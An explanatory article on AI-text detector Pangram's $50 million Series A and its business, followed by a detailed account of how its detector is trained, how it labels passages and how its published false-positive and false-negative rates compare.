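# Pangram's $50 million funding round and the evidence for its AI text detector

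## The $50 million round and the company that raised it

An AI detector is software that estimates whether a person or an AI model made a text, image or video. Demand comes mostly from people who need to know that a human wrote what they receive, such as teachers marking essays or websites that publish customer reviews. Pangram, a New York company founded by two Stanford graduates in 2023, sells one of the best-known detectors. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Max Spero, announced that it had raised $50 million. Its previous round, of $9 million, had become public about four months earlier.

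AI text detectors had a poor reputation when Pangram started. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, shut down its own detector in 2023 because of its poor accuracy, according to The Star's *Sick of AI-generated content?* (2026). Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector* cites a 2023 study that tested 14 tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", and notes that Pangram was not one of them. Pangram's value to its customers, and so to its investors, depends on how much less often its detector errs.

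### The December round

Spero announced on the company's blog that Pangram had raised $50 million in a Series A led by Andreessen Horowitz, with FirstMark, Menlo Ventures, ScOp Venture Capital and Haystack also investing (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Pangram Announces a Round of Fundraising Led by Andreessen Horowitz*). A Series A is usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital, after the smaller seed investments that pay for a first product. The lead investor normally negotiates the share price, and the others buy on the same terms. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is among the largest venture capital firms in the United States.

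Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and FirstMark are new investors in Pangram, while Menlo, ScOp and Haystack already owned part of it. The existing owners' decision to buy more is mildly encouraging, since they know the company's accounts better than outsiders do, though they also gain on paper whenever a new round raises the share price. Andreessen Horowitz had turned Pangram down at an earlier stage. Olivia Moore, a partner there, called that decision "a mistake that I got to correct this year" (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI detector Pangram raises $50M from a16z, months after a $9M round*).

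Pangram plans to spend the money on research into detection for text, images and video. *Pangram Raises $50 Million From Andreessen Horowitz to Spot AI-Generated Text* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Andreessen Horowitz describing Pangram as "the foundational layer that makes that human input verifiable". The argument is that people will pay for proof of human authorship because it becomes scarce as AI output becomes cheap and plentiful. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, made much the same case in July, telling the New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that AI detection is a "universal need".

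Pangram provided the amount and the list of investors, but not the valuation. Stanciuc took the $250 million figure from the Irish news site Silicon Republic, and the figure of about $50 million for the July round from Bloomberg. Pangram did not disclose its valuation in December, according to Faisal, and its July press release gave none either. Both numbers may well be right, as valuations often reach reporters through people close to a deal, but the company has not confirmed them.

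The $250 million valuation could also be either "pre-money", meaning what investors agreed the company was worth before their cash arrived, or "post-money", meaning that value plus the cash. If it is post-money, the new investors' $50 million bought 20% of the company (50/250). If it is pre-money, the company was worth $300 million after the round, and they bought 16.7% (50/300). Stanciuc's wording, that the round values Pangram at $250 million, fits the post-money reading slightly better but doesn't settle the question.

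The same doubt affects the comparison with July. Some of any increase in Pangram's value is simply the new cash, so the fair comparison is between its value just after the July round and its value just before the December round. On the reading least favourable to Pangram, the July figure of $50 million excluded the $9 million raised then, and the December figure of $250 million included the new $50 million, so its value rose from $59 million to $200 million, or about 3.4 times. On the most favourable reading, the July figure included the new money and the December figure excluded it, so its value rose fivefold in four months, from $50 million to $250 million.

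### Earlier money and the Anthropic connection

Pangram raised little before 2026. In June 2025 it announced that it had closed a seed round of more than $2.7 million, which brought its total to $3.98 million, including $1.25 million of pre-seed money. SiliconANGLE's *Pangram Labs raises $9M to launch more accurate AI detection* (2026) put the total after the $9 million July round at almost $13 million. The Series A brings it to about $63 million, nearly four fifths of it from the new round.

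| Announced | Round | Amount | Lead | Other investors | Valuation in press reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | Pre-seed | $1.25 million | Haystack | | |
| June 2025 | Seed | $2.7 million | ScOp | Script Capital, Cadenza, individuals | |
| 29 July 2026 | Later seed | $9 million | Menlo Ventures | Haystack, ScOp, Script Capital, Cadenza | About $50 million (Bloomberg) |
| 3 December 2026 | Series A | $50 million | Andreessen Horowitz | FirstMark, Menlo Ventures, ScOp, Haystack | $250 million (Silicon Republic) |

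These are the dates when Pangram announced the deals, and start-ups often sign a deal months before announcing it. Indicator mentioned a report that Pangram had raised $10 million in seed funding in March. That amount is close enough to $9 million to suggest it was the same money. If so, Menlo set its price in early spring, and the rise in Pangram's value took closer to nine months than four.

The source of the July money is also slightly unclear. Pangram (2026), SiliconANGLE and The Star all named Menlo Ventures as the leader of the round. Only Faisal, writing for a small technology news site, attributed it to Menlo's Anthology Fund. The detail matters mainly because Menlo's partner in that fund is Anthropic, the AI developer whose chatbot Claude produces some of the writing that Pangram's detector has to recognise.

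Anthropic's part in the fund is small. Anthropic described the fund as a $100 million initiative, financed by Menlo, for start-ups that build on Anthropic's technology. Anthropic takes no stake in those start-ups, according to MediaPost's *Menlo Ventures Forms $100M AI Fund, Takes Page From 2008 Apple Deal*. It gives them access to its models, $25,000 in free credits and regular contact with its staff, according to Menlo Ventures' *Powering AI Innovation*. The credits equal about 0.3% of a $9 million round. So even if Faisal is right about the source of the money, the fund gives Anthropic no ownership of Pangram.

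Whichever fund Menlo used, it has invested in both Anthropic, whose product writes text, and Pangram, whose product detects such text. Menlo was already an investor in Anthropic when the two set up the Anthology Fund, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Menlo Ventures Launch $100 Million AI Startup Fund*. Heer complained more broadly that all five firms in the December round profit both from AI and from the remedy for the problems it creates.

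### Founders, products and customers

Spero and his co-founder Bradley Emi, both 30 in July 2026, met in their first-year dormitory at Stanford and studied in the university's AI laboratory. Both took master's degrees in computer science. Emi, now Pangram's chief technology officer, went to Tesla and worked under Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Spero went to Google and then to Nuro, a maker of self-driving vehicles. By Pangram's account, he led Nuro's work on active learning, a method in which engineers look for the examples that are hardest for a model and train it further on those. He brought this approach to Pangram. Soni reported for Reuters in June 2025 that the company uses a feedback loop to find tricky texts and create similar ones to train on.

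The two started the company after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, expecting machine-written text to soon flood the internet. Soni still counted only eight employees in June 2025. By July 2026 the company had about 25 full-time staff, according to *One pager brief on Pangram Labs*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

Pangram's main product is its text detector, which labels each part of a pasted passage or uploaded file as human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. AI-assisted means that a person wrote the text and an AI model then changed it, or that the two wrote it together. An editor can therefore see which paragraphs the detector flagged. Pangram released version 4 on 29 July 2026, the day it announced the Menlo investment. It promised better results on mixed writing and on text that has gone through a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites AI text so that detectors take it for human writing. By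 December the current version was 4.1.

Pangram added image and video detection later. In July it opened a trial version of an image detector, which it said was 99.5% accurate in its own tests. *Introducing Pangram Image 1.0* (Kasahara, 2026) presented the finished version on 4 November, along with a faster model, video support, a Chrome extension and an interface that lets other companies' software submit files for checking. Pangram was therefore already selling a video detector by the time of the December announcement, and was raising money to improve it.

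Some AI developers make such material recognisable in another way, by putting a watermark, a hidden statistical mark, into whatever their models produce, as Google does with SynthID. SiliconANGLE pointed out that a watermark helps only with models whose developers add one, so a detector that works from the content alone can still be useful. Emi has said that even such a detector faces a difficulty, because real and AI-generated material often appear in the same image. His example is a real photograph of a billboard carrying an AI-generated advertisement, where a single verdict on the whole picture would mislead either way.

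In June 2025 Pangram said that thousands of businesses relied on its software, mainly to check product reviews, and that use was growing in schools and universities. A year later most of its revenue came from individual subscribers, who paid $20 a month, according to The Star. The cheapest plan had cost $15 in 2025. Its users include writers, journalists and academics. Monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 in June 2026, and annualized revenue grew 35-fold over the same year.

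The company declined to disclose its revenue, and a 35-fold increase could be from a very small base. If all 120,000 monthly users had paid $20, individual subscriptions would have brought in $2.4 million a month, or about $29 million a year. The real figure was probably far lower, because Pangram lets people try the detector for free.

Pangram's organisational customers are better known than its individual ones, even if they bring in less money. Its home page, *AI Detector*, lists Substack, a newsletter platform; Quora, a question-and-answer site; NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news outlets; and Featured and HARO, which connect journalists with sources. Pangram has also signed contracts with several universities and publishers. It works with PubShield, which scans manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism, and with Tremau, a content moderation company.

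The Substack partnership, which began in July 2026, is the most visible of these. Readers can scan a post to check whether a chatbot wrote it, and can choose not to see AI-generated posts. *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review profile of Spero, traces the deal to a personal introduction. Jasmine Sun, a technology writer who had once worked at Substack, kept telling people there that they should work with Pangram. In June, the day after attending a dinner that Pangram hosted, she made the case to Chris Best, a Substack co-founder who was already worried about machine-written newsletters. He asked her to introduce him to Spero, and she did.

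Pangram sells the same software to a subscriber who privately checks a suspicious email and to a platform that lets every reader check every author, but a mistake does far more harm on the platform. Some Substack authors immediately objected to the partnership.

### Two kinds of error

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper from the University of Chicago, gives the standard definitions of a detector's two error rates. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector wrongly labels as AI. If students write 200 essays unaided and the detector flags 2 of them, its false positive rate is 1%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector fails to label as AI. If a chatbot writes 50 essays and the detector labels 5 of them as human, its false negative rate is 10%.

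A detector's false positive rate and false negative rate mean little without each other. A detector that labeled every text human would never accuse anyone falsely, but it would also catch no AI writing. News reports don't always distinguish the two rates. The Star reported Pangram's headline claim as being able to tell correctly, 9,999 times out of 10,000, whether a text was AI-generated, but the company's figure of one error in 10,000 is a false positive rate. It covers only human texts and doesn't measure how much AI writing the detector misses.

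A third quantity, the base rate, is a fact about the pile of texts and has nothing to do with the detector. It is the share of all checked texts that really are AI-written: if a chatbot wrote 100 of the 1,000 essays a school collects, the base rate is 10%. It matters because a teacher who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is that this particular flag is wrong, and the false positive rate alone cannot answer that. Write b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and m for the false negative rate. Then

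share of flags that are wrong = f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b].

The numerator is the number of human texts the detector flags, and the denominator is the total number of texts it flags. If a detector has the rates from the examples above, 1% for false positives and 10% for false negatives, its results on 10,000 essays depend on the base rate. At a base rate of 10%, it catches 900 of the 1,000 AI essays and flags 90 of the 9,000 human ones, so about one flag in eleven is false. At a base rate of 1%, it catches 90 of the 100 AI essays and flags 99 of the 9,900 human ones, so more than half of its flags are false even though its error rates haven't changed.

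This is why a very low false positive rate is so valuable commercially. If the detector wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 human texts, and the other numbers in the last example stayed the same, it would flag about one human-written essay alongside the 90 AI-written ones. A school could act on the detector's flags with far more confidence, provided the rate held for its own students' writing.

People usually consider a false accusation worse than a missed AI essay. A miss leaves the teacher no worse off than having no detector, but a falsely accused student has to prove they didn't use AI and can face a serious penalty. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, a university teacher describes running Pangram on all reading responses in spring 2026, giving zeros to those written by AI and referring students who lied about it to the university's conduct office. The teacher also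 required a link to each text's version history, which honest students could use as evidence. Even so, an unprecedented number of students dropped the courses in the first week, after hearing the policy.

Spero told Bloomberg that Pangram treats a false alarm as ten times worse than a miss, Stanciuc reported. Taken literally, this implies that Pangram should flag a text only when the probability that it is AI-written, given all the evidence, is above 10/11, or about 91%. If that probability is p, flagging the text has an expected harm of 10 × (1 − p), and letting it pass has an expected harm of p. A university that thought a false accusation a hundred times worse than a miss would set the threshold at about 99%.

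The right ratio depends on what happens after a flag. A site that hides suspected fake reviews may care more about misses, since a wrongly hidden review harms its author very little. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, similarly says that some organisations will be more reluctant than others to flag human work wrongly, and that they can raise the decision threshold, the score above which a detector labels a text as AI. A higher threshold lets more AI text through.

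## How Pangram's text detector works

The older way to detect AI writing is to measure how predictable the words are. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, gives every possible next word a probability. Chatbots mostly pick words that such a model rates as likely, while people make odder choices. A detector can therefore run a text through a language model and calculate its perplexity:

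perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) ]

Here n is the number of words, and p is the probability the model gave to each word, given the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10, as if the writer had chosen each word from ten equally likely options. Low perplexity suggests that AI wrote the text. The original version of GPTZero, a rival detector, combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies through the text.

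Pangram instead trains a classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples of human and AI writing. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) gave two main reasons for avoiding perplexity. First, language models are trained on well-known human texts such as the Declaration of Independence, which makes those texts very predictable to the models, so a perplexity detector labels them as AI-written. Second, calculating perplexity exactly requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the text, which outsiders can get only for open models. For a closed model like GPT-4, the detector must use estimates from a weaker model.

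Based on a few hundred scans, Kharisma (2026) claims in *Pangram 4 review* that Pangram measures how predictable each token (a word or piece of a word) is. That conflicts with the founders' description. A classifier built on a language model might well learn to pick up on predictability, but Pangram doesn't calculate perplexity and compare it with a cutoff.

Classifiers tend to do badly on texts unlike those in their training set, as Emi and Spero acknowledge. The detector that OpenAI withdrew in 2023 was also a classifier. Pangram's founders credit their better results mainly to their choice of training examples and describe the network itself as fairly ordinary.

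### Synthetic mirrors

For their 2024 model, Emi and Spero collected about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before chatbots were common. More than half were product and business reviews, another 7 million came from books, and only 23,000 were student essays.

If Pangram had built the AI half of its training set by simply asking chatbots for reviews and essays, the classifier would have learned the topics, lengths and levels of sophistication typical of chatbots. For example, if the human texts were mostly restaurant reviews and the AI texts were mostly essays on climate change, a network could separate most of the texts by looking for words about food. It would then probably mislabel a student's own essay about climate change as AI.

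Pangram avoids this problem by using synthetic mirrors, which are AI texts made to match human texts in topic and kind. For a 120-word, four-star review of a café, Pangram prompts a model to write a four-star review of the same café in about 120 words. For a student essay, the model first generates a title for the original and then writes an essay of the same length under that title. Some prompts also include the human author's opening sentences for the model to continue, which brings its style closer to the author's and makes the two texts harder to tell apart. Because the texts in each pair share their subject and length, the classifier has to rely mostly on style.

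The mirrors also have to exclude the openings chatbots often use, such as "Sure, here is an essay", because a network would quickly learn to look for those and little else. To prevent this, Pangram's engineers adjusted the prompts by hand for each kind of writing and used filters to remove any such openings that remained.

### The search for hard negatives

Emi and Spero trained classifiers on increasingly large samples of random pairs, and the improvement levelled off at about 40,000 examples for each kind of writing, or roughly 400,000 in all. Even with a million examples, accuracy did not get above 98%. They think this is because most pairs are too easy. A network learns by correcting its errors, and an example it already classifies correctly with near certainty produces almost no correction.

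Pangram therefore searched for hard negatives, human texts that the detector wrongly flags as AI-written. It trained a model on a random sample of human texts and their mirrors, then ran the model over the whole training pool. From the human texts that were wrongly flagged, it took up to 10,000 of each kind of writing, generated a mirror for each text, added both to the training set and trained the model again. It repeated this process until the model stopped improving.

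The new mirrors matter as much as the human texts. Suppose the first model wrongly flags a hotel review as AI because its author writes neat, balanced sentences. Pangram adds the review to the training set, labeled as human, along with its mirror, an AI imitation labeled as AI. The mirror probably has neat sentences too, so the model can't tell the two apart by neatness and has to find a finer difference.

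Pangram reports that the false positive rate on about four million human texts kept out of the search fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. The rate also fell on emails, which Pangram had left out of training entirely. This is decent evidence that the model had learned something general rather than just memorising awkward cases. Emi and Spero write that results did not change on student essays, which were too few for the search, but their table shows the false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%.

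The search covers only human texts that the model flags as AI-written, not AI texts that it misses. This fits the company's view that a false alarm is much worse than a miss.

### How EditLens scores AI editing

The 2024 model could label text only as human or AI. But many people use chatbots to edit what they have already written. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study in which about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT were to change the user's own text. Three of the paper's four authors work at Pangram.

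Thai and colleagues distinguish two kinds of mixed text. In heterogeneous text, every word has one author and there is a boundary between the human and machine parts, as when a person writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next. If a person instead writes a paragraph and asks a chatbot to rephrase it, they call the result homogeneous. Every sentence then combines the person's ideas with the chatbot's wording, so it makes little sense to attribute individual words to one or the other. EditLens is their method for detecting homogeneous text.

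To make training examples, they took human texts from before the release of ChatGPT and had AI models edit them, using a collection of 303 instructions that ranged from fixing the grammar to rewriting everything. They also generated a synthetic mirror of each original as an example of fully AI-generated text. Since they had both the original x and the edited version y, they could measure how far the edit had moved the text. One of their measures converts each text into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, called an embedding, and takes the cosine distance between the two lists:

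s = 1 − cos(embedding of x, embedding of y)

They treated a distance of up to 0.03 as too small to count, since it might reflect a single comma, and a distance of 0.15 or more as a complete rewrite. In between, the target score rises in a straight line:

target = (s − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03)

An edit with a distance of 0.09 therefore gets a target of 0.5.

Their other measure, soft n-grams, is the share of phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. They note that it doesn't detect an edit if the AI only deletes sentences, because every remaining phrase still has its match.

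The detector never sees the original when a customer submits a text. It has to estimate from the edited version alone how far an AI has probably moved it. In the best versions of EditLens, the model sorts a text into one of four buckets, from least to most edited, and gives each bucket a probability. The final score is the average of the bucket midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1 the midpoints are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. If the model gives the buckets probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30%, the score is

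0.1 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.3 × 0.875 = 0.6.

This is an estimate of how much the text differs from an original that the detector doesn't have and that may not exist. It does not mean that AI wrote 60% of the words. If a person naturally writes the way chatbots edit, the estimate will be too high.

To test whether the distance matches what people mean by "more AI," Thai and colleagues asked a small panel of three people with long exposure to AI writing to compare 100 pairs of edited texts and pick the more heavily edited one in each. They treated the cosine measure as a fourth judge and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was moderate, with an alpha of 0.67 when ties were left out and a lower value when they were included.

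According to *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026), EditLens entered the commercial product with version 3.0. By May 2026, customers received a score, which *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) divides into four bands: human (up to 0.25), lightly AI-assisted (0.25 to 0.5), moderately AI-assisted (0.5 to 0.75) and AI (0.75 and above). Pangram has also released two small versions of EditLens for non-commercial use, so other researchers can examine the method even though they cannot inspect the product's internals.

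### The Pangram 4 network

Version 3 cut a long document into blocks before classifying them, so its verdicts were fairly coarse. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) describes version 4 as better at finding the boundary between human and AI passages and at spotting AI help scattered through a text. Version 4 does this by labelling every token separately and then tidying up the labels.

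The detector's backbone is an open-weight language model, one that anyone can download. It is a "mixture of experts", a network that uses only some of its parts for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. Utomo (2026), in *Pangram 4*, draws on Pangram's model card, the company's public description of the system, and notes that the card does not give the base model's name or size.

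Pangram adapted this model with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small adapter for each layer it modifies. Where a layer multiplies its input by a large matrix W, LoRA replaces W with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices, and trains only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Pangram trained two adapters in sequence, merging the first into the model before training the second. Training took four days in total on eight Nvidia H100 processors, a modest amount of computing for an AI company.

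Four small classifiers, or "heads", then work from the backbone's output.

| Head | What it judges | Possible answers | Affects the final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | A window of text | 15 classes of overall AI involvement | Yes |
| Token | Each token | Human, AI-assisted, AI-generated | Yes |
| Mixed authorship | A segment | Mixed or not mixed | Yes |
| Humanizer | A segment | Human, AI-generated, AI-edited, humanized AI | No |

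The humanizer head's output doesn't affect whether Pangram labels a passage human or AI, and its errors during training don't change the backbone. A customer who wants to know whether someone disguised a text has to check the humanizer score separately.

Labelling single tokens is awkward for a causal language model because it processes each word using only the words before it. This suits a chatbot, which has not yet written the rest of the sentence, but a detector has the whole text, and the last word of a paragraph may make the first much easier to judge. Pangram 4 therefore repeats the input. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026), a study of the general technique, explains that this works because every word in the second copy comes after the complete first copy, so its representation can draw on the words that follow it in the original. Repetition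 makes the input longer but requires no change to the model's design.

The network handles 512 tokens at a time, which is very roughly 400 English words. It divides a longer document into overlapping windows, each starting 256 tokens after the last. In a document of 1,024 tokens, the windows cover tokens 1 to 512, 257 to 768 and 513 to 1,024. Token 300 appears near the middle of the first window and near the beginning of the second. If one window gives it a 40% probability of being AI-generated and the other gives it 60%, the average is 50%. Because the windows overlap, a token close to the edge of one is usually also scored in another with more context on both sides.

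### From tokens to passages

If Pangram simply gave each token its most probable label, the result would be speckled. An isolated "moreover" in a human paragraph might come out as AI-generated, though nobody asks a chatbot for one word. Pangram 4 therefore chooses the labels for the whole document together, using a conditional random field, a statistical model of sequences in which neighbouring labels influence one another. In simplified form, it looks for the sequence of labels y₁, …, yₙ with the highest value of

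Σ eₜ(yₜ) − Σ c(yₜ₋₁, yₜ).

The first sum runs over all tokens, and eₜ(yₜ) is the support for giving token t the label yₜ, including evidence from the segment and mixed-authorship heads. The second sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring tokens, and c is the penalty for switching labels, which is zero if the two labels are the same.

A toy example with only two labels shows the effect. Suppose that five tokens have probabilities of being AI-generated of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Take the logarithm of each label's probability as its support, and set the penalty at 1.5 per switch. The three most relevant sequences, with H for human and A for AI, score as follows:

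| Labels | Support | Switching penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H H A H H | −0.64 | 3.00 | −3.64 |
| H H H H H | −2.03 | 0 | −2.03 |
| A A A A A | −9.43 | 0 | −9.43 |

On its own, the third token looks like AI. Labelling it AI raises the support by about 1.39, but requires a switch into AI and another back out, which carry a combined penalty of 3. The decoder therefore relabels it as human. If three tokens in a row each had an AI probability of 0.8, the gain would be about 4.16, and the decoder would keep the AI label. These numbers are invented, but the real decoder makes the same trade-off, which lets it remove isolated labels while keeping longer passages.

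Three labels and 512 tokens allow 3⁵¹² possible sequences, too many to check one by one. Pangram instead uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text one token at a time and keeps only the best sequence so far that ends in each label. *Cascaded Text Generation with Markov Transformers* (2020) explains that the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of labels when only neighbouring labels interact. This makes the exact method impractical for choosing among tens of thousands of words, but with three labels it takes only about nine comparisons per token.

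A final step gives each sentence a single label, in effect by taking a vote across its tokens, and Pangram requires each passage to be at least about two sentences long. The result is much easier to read than individually coloured words, but a single AI-written sentence in the middle of a human-written paragraph will often go unmarked.

### Reading the result

Pangram then adds up the characters under each label. It classifies the document as human if at least 90% of the characters are labeled human, as AI if at least 80% are labeled AI-generated, and as mixed otherwise. Utomo writes that a document that is 85% AI-generated would count as mixed, but under these thresholds it counts as AI. A document is classified as mixed if a chatbot polished every paragraph, or if a person wrote half and a chatbot wrote the other half, and only the breakdown into passages shows which of these happened.

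The scores for individual passages are easy to misread. Pangram calculates its AI assistance score as

P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted).

The model gives a score of 0.5 both to a passage it classifies with certainty as human-written and AI-edited, and to one it rates as equally likely to be purely human or purely AI. Pangram also attaches a confidence rating of low, medium or high, which reflects how strongly the decoder favours one label over the others. The company warns that this rating is not a calibrated probability, so "high" does not correspond to a fixed accuracy rate such as 95%.

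A passage's label can also depend on the surrounding text. Utomo quotes a teacher who scanned a student's work and found that some paragraphs were marked green in one section but red in the next, which repeated them with new material added. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes the same effect in version 4.1, where sentences changed category even though their wording stayed the same. Pangram lists this as a known limitation. It follows from the detector's design, because the network uses context to classify each token and the decoder favours giving neighbouring tokens the same label. Utomo advises scanning a whole document once instead of in pieces, which avoids contradictory results but doesn't establish which result was right.

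### Texts outside its scope

Pangram 4 needs at least 50 words, and the company designed it for prose in complete sentences. According to the model card, short conversational replies, single-fact answers, source code, tables of contents, reference lists, templated writing, technical manuals and heavily mathematical text are outside its main scope or more prone to error. Much of this writing leaves little choice of wording. Two people who write the same assembly instructions will produce nearly the same text, and so will a chatbot, so the classifier has few differences in style to detect.

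Formatting can also affect the result. Pangram recommends removing headers and footers before a scan, and prefers raw text or Word files because converting a PDF can introduce stray characters and breaks. Masrour and colleagues listed bullet points among the formats more likely to cause false positives in version 3.3. Kharisma quotes a teacher who removed three bullet marks from a text, without changing the words, and saw the verdict change to human. This is a single anecdote, but users can easily repeat the test on a disputed text.

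The exclusions that Kharisma quotes from the version 4 model card don't mention AI translations, which are hard for any detector of this kind to classify. If a chatbot translates someone's French essay into English, all the English wording is AI-generated even though a person wrote the original argument.

Version 4.1 was in service by early November 2026, but it is unclear what Pangram changed in it.

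### Who wrote it, and why

The detector analyzes only the text itself. It does not compare the writing with an author's earlier work, so it cannot tell one person's writing from another's, and an essay that a student's friend wrote will pass as human-written. Thai and colleagues write that their aim is "not to attribute authorship" but to estimate how much an AI changed a text.

Authorship can also mean having the ideas, which a detector of prose can tell us little about. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) separates the source of a document's ideas from the source of its wording, which gives four combinations of human and AI. The study does not score Pangram 4.1 on texts that combine human ideas with AI wording. That seems fair, because an AI verdict would be right about the wording but could mislead someone who wanted to know whose ideas they were.

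Even the origin of the wording can be hard to determine when a document combines text from several sources. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* describes a scan of a 2024 journal article that openly included passages written by ChatGPT. Pangram 4.1 rated the PDF 93% human, and placed some of the passages attributed to ChatGPT in segments that it labelled human with high confidence. The paper does not present this as proof of a general failure, because the PDF also contained references and editorial material. Still, a reader who relied on the scan would have wrongly concluded that a person wrote some of the passages attributed to ChatGPT.

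A verdict also doesn't show why someone used AI. The label "AI-assisted" can apply to a dyslexic student who had a chatbot correct the spelling, if the corrections were extensive enough to register, and to a student who broke the rules by having it rework a weak draft. To tell the two apart, a teacher has to ask the student or check the draft history or the terms of the assignment. Emi and Spero "strongly discourage" using the detector as the sole arbiter in cases of academic misconduct, and ask users to combine it with other evidence. A plagiarism checker can supply some of that evidence by identifying the source a student copied, so that anyone can compare the two texts. Pangram can highlight the sentences it classifies as AI-generated, but it can't provide an original for comparison.

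## Error rates in Pangram's own tests

Pangram advertises a false positive rate of one in 10,000, or 0.01%, but its own documents contain many other figures, which vary with the version and the texts tested. Pangram's 2024 *Technical Report on High Accuracy AI-generated Text Detection* gave a rate of 0.19%. The one-in-10,000 figure appears in a company post by Emi (2025), *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. Masrour and colleagues published results for version 3.3 in May 2026. For version 4, Kharisma and The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* both report the same two headline rates from the company's model card.

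| Date | Version | Texts tested | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | First model | Human and AI texts of ten kinds | Almost 2,000 | 0.19% false positives |
| March 2025 | Then current | Human texts of 22 kinds | Not given by kind | About 0.01% false positives overall, 0% to 0.23% by kind |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | Human texts in 12 sets | 473,826 | 0.00% to 0.49% false positives |
| May 2026 | 3.3 | AI texts in three sets | 92,919 | 0.00% to 1.50% false negatives |
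| July 2026 | 4 | English web texts by humans | 1,000,000 | 0.0041% false positives |
| July 2026 | 4 | Texts from 26 AI models | 519,993 | 0.3396% false negatives |

If about half of the 2,000 documents were human-written, the early figure of 0.19% rests on only two false flags. The version 4 rate rests on 41 false flags in a million texts, which is enough for a fairly precise estimate. Kharisma quotes a 95% confidence interval of 0.0032% to 0.0050%. A standard calculation from 41 errors gives a slightly wider interval, about 0.003% to 0.0055%, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

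### The one-in-10,000 claim

Pangram was still using the one-in-10,000 figure in July 2026, when version 3.3 was in service, but the company's own results for that version were worse. Multiplying each rate that Masrour and colleagues list by the size of its test set gives about 187 of 473,826 human texts wrongly flagged as AI, or one in 2,500. Poems account for a third of those errors, and the rate without them is about one in 3,700. The rate for English academic writing was 0.02%, twice the advertised figure.

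The Decoder reports that version 4 produced 14 times fewer false positives than its predecessor. Since version 4's rate was 0.0041%, version 3's would be about 0.057%, or one error in about 1,700 texts. So the advertised rate was too optimistic for version 3.3, while version 4 does better than advertised, at least on English web pages.

Error rates also vary by the kind of writing, and some changed sharply between Pangram's 2025 and 2026 reports. The rate for poetry rose from 0.05% to 0.49%, while the rate for recipes fell from 0.23% to 0.02%. Pangram probably changed the poems and recipes in its tests, since it seems unlikely that the detector became ten times worse at one and ten times better at the other. If so, comparing the two sets of figures can't show whether the detector improved between versions.

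The miss rates also depend on the test. Version 3.3 missed at most 1.5% of the AI texts in each of its three test sets, but Pangram 3 missed 1.99% of the AI texts that the company later used to test version 4. Version 3.3.2 missed 5.1% of the texts from Google's Gemini models, while version 4 missed 0.5%. Among individual models, version 4 had its highest miss rate on Grok 4.3, at 0.6%.

Pangram's home page adds a claim of "99.9%+" accuracy, and Utomo found 99.98% and "over 99%" elsewhere on the site. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. With b for the base rate, f for the false positive rate and m for the false negative rate, as before,

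accuracy = (1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − m).

At version 4's error rates, accuracy is 99.83% if half the texts are AI-written, 99.9% if about 29% are, and 99.98% if about 5% are. All of the site's figures could therefore be true of the same detector, which makes them nearly useless to a buyer who doesn't know the mix of AI and human texts. Emily (2026) objects to accuracy claims for this reason in *Pangram is not an oracle*.

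Emily also criticises company posts that give only one of the two error rates. One reports that version 4 missed two of 1,000 texts from Gemini 3.8 Flash but includes no human texts. Another reports no false positives on 25,996 student essays but includes no AI texts. The model card gives both rates, but someone who finds one of these posts through a search engine may never see the card.

She finds the perfect score on the student essays suspicious, because perfect results often mean that something went wrong in the test. But at a rate of 0.0041%, Pangram should expect about one false flag in 25,996 essays and would get none about a third of the time, so the score is not very surprising. The true rate may still be above zero. As a rule of thumb, if n texts produce no errors, the true rate is probably below 3/n, which is about 0.012% for these essays. The company also reports no false flags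 for each subgroup, such as students with disabilities or those still learning English. For a group of 1,000 essays, that result would rule out only rates above about 0.3%.

### A check on the published figures

A ROC curve plots the share of AI texts that a detector catches against the share of human texts it wrongly flags, across all decision thresholds. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

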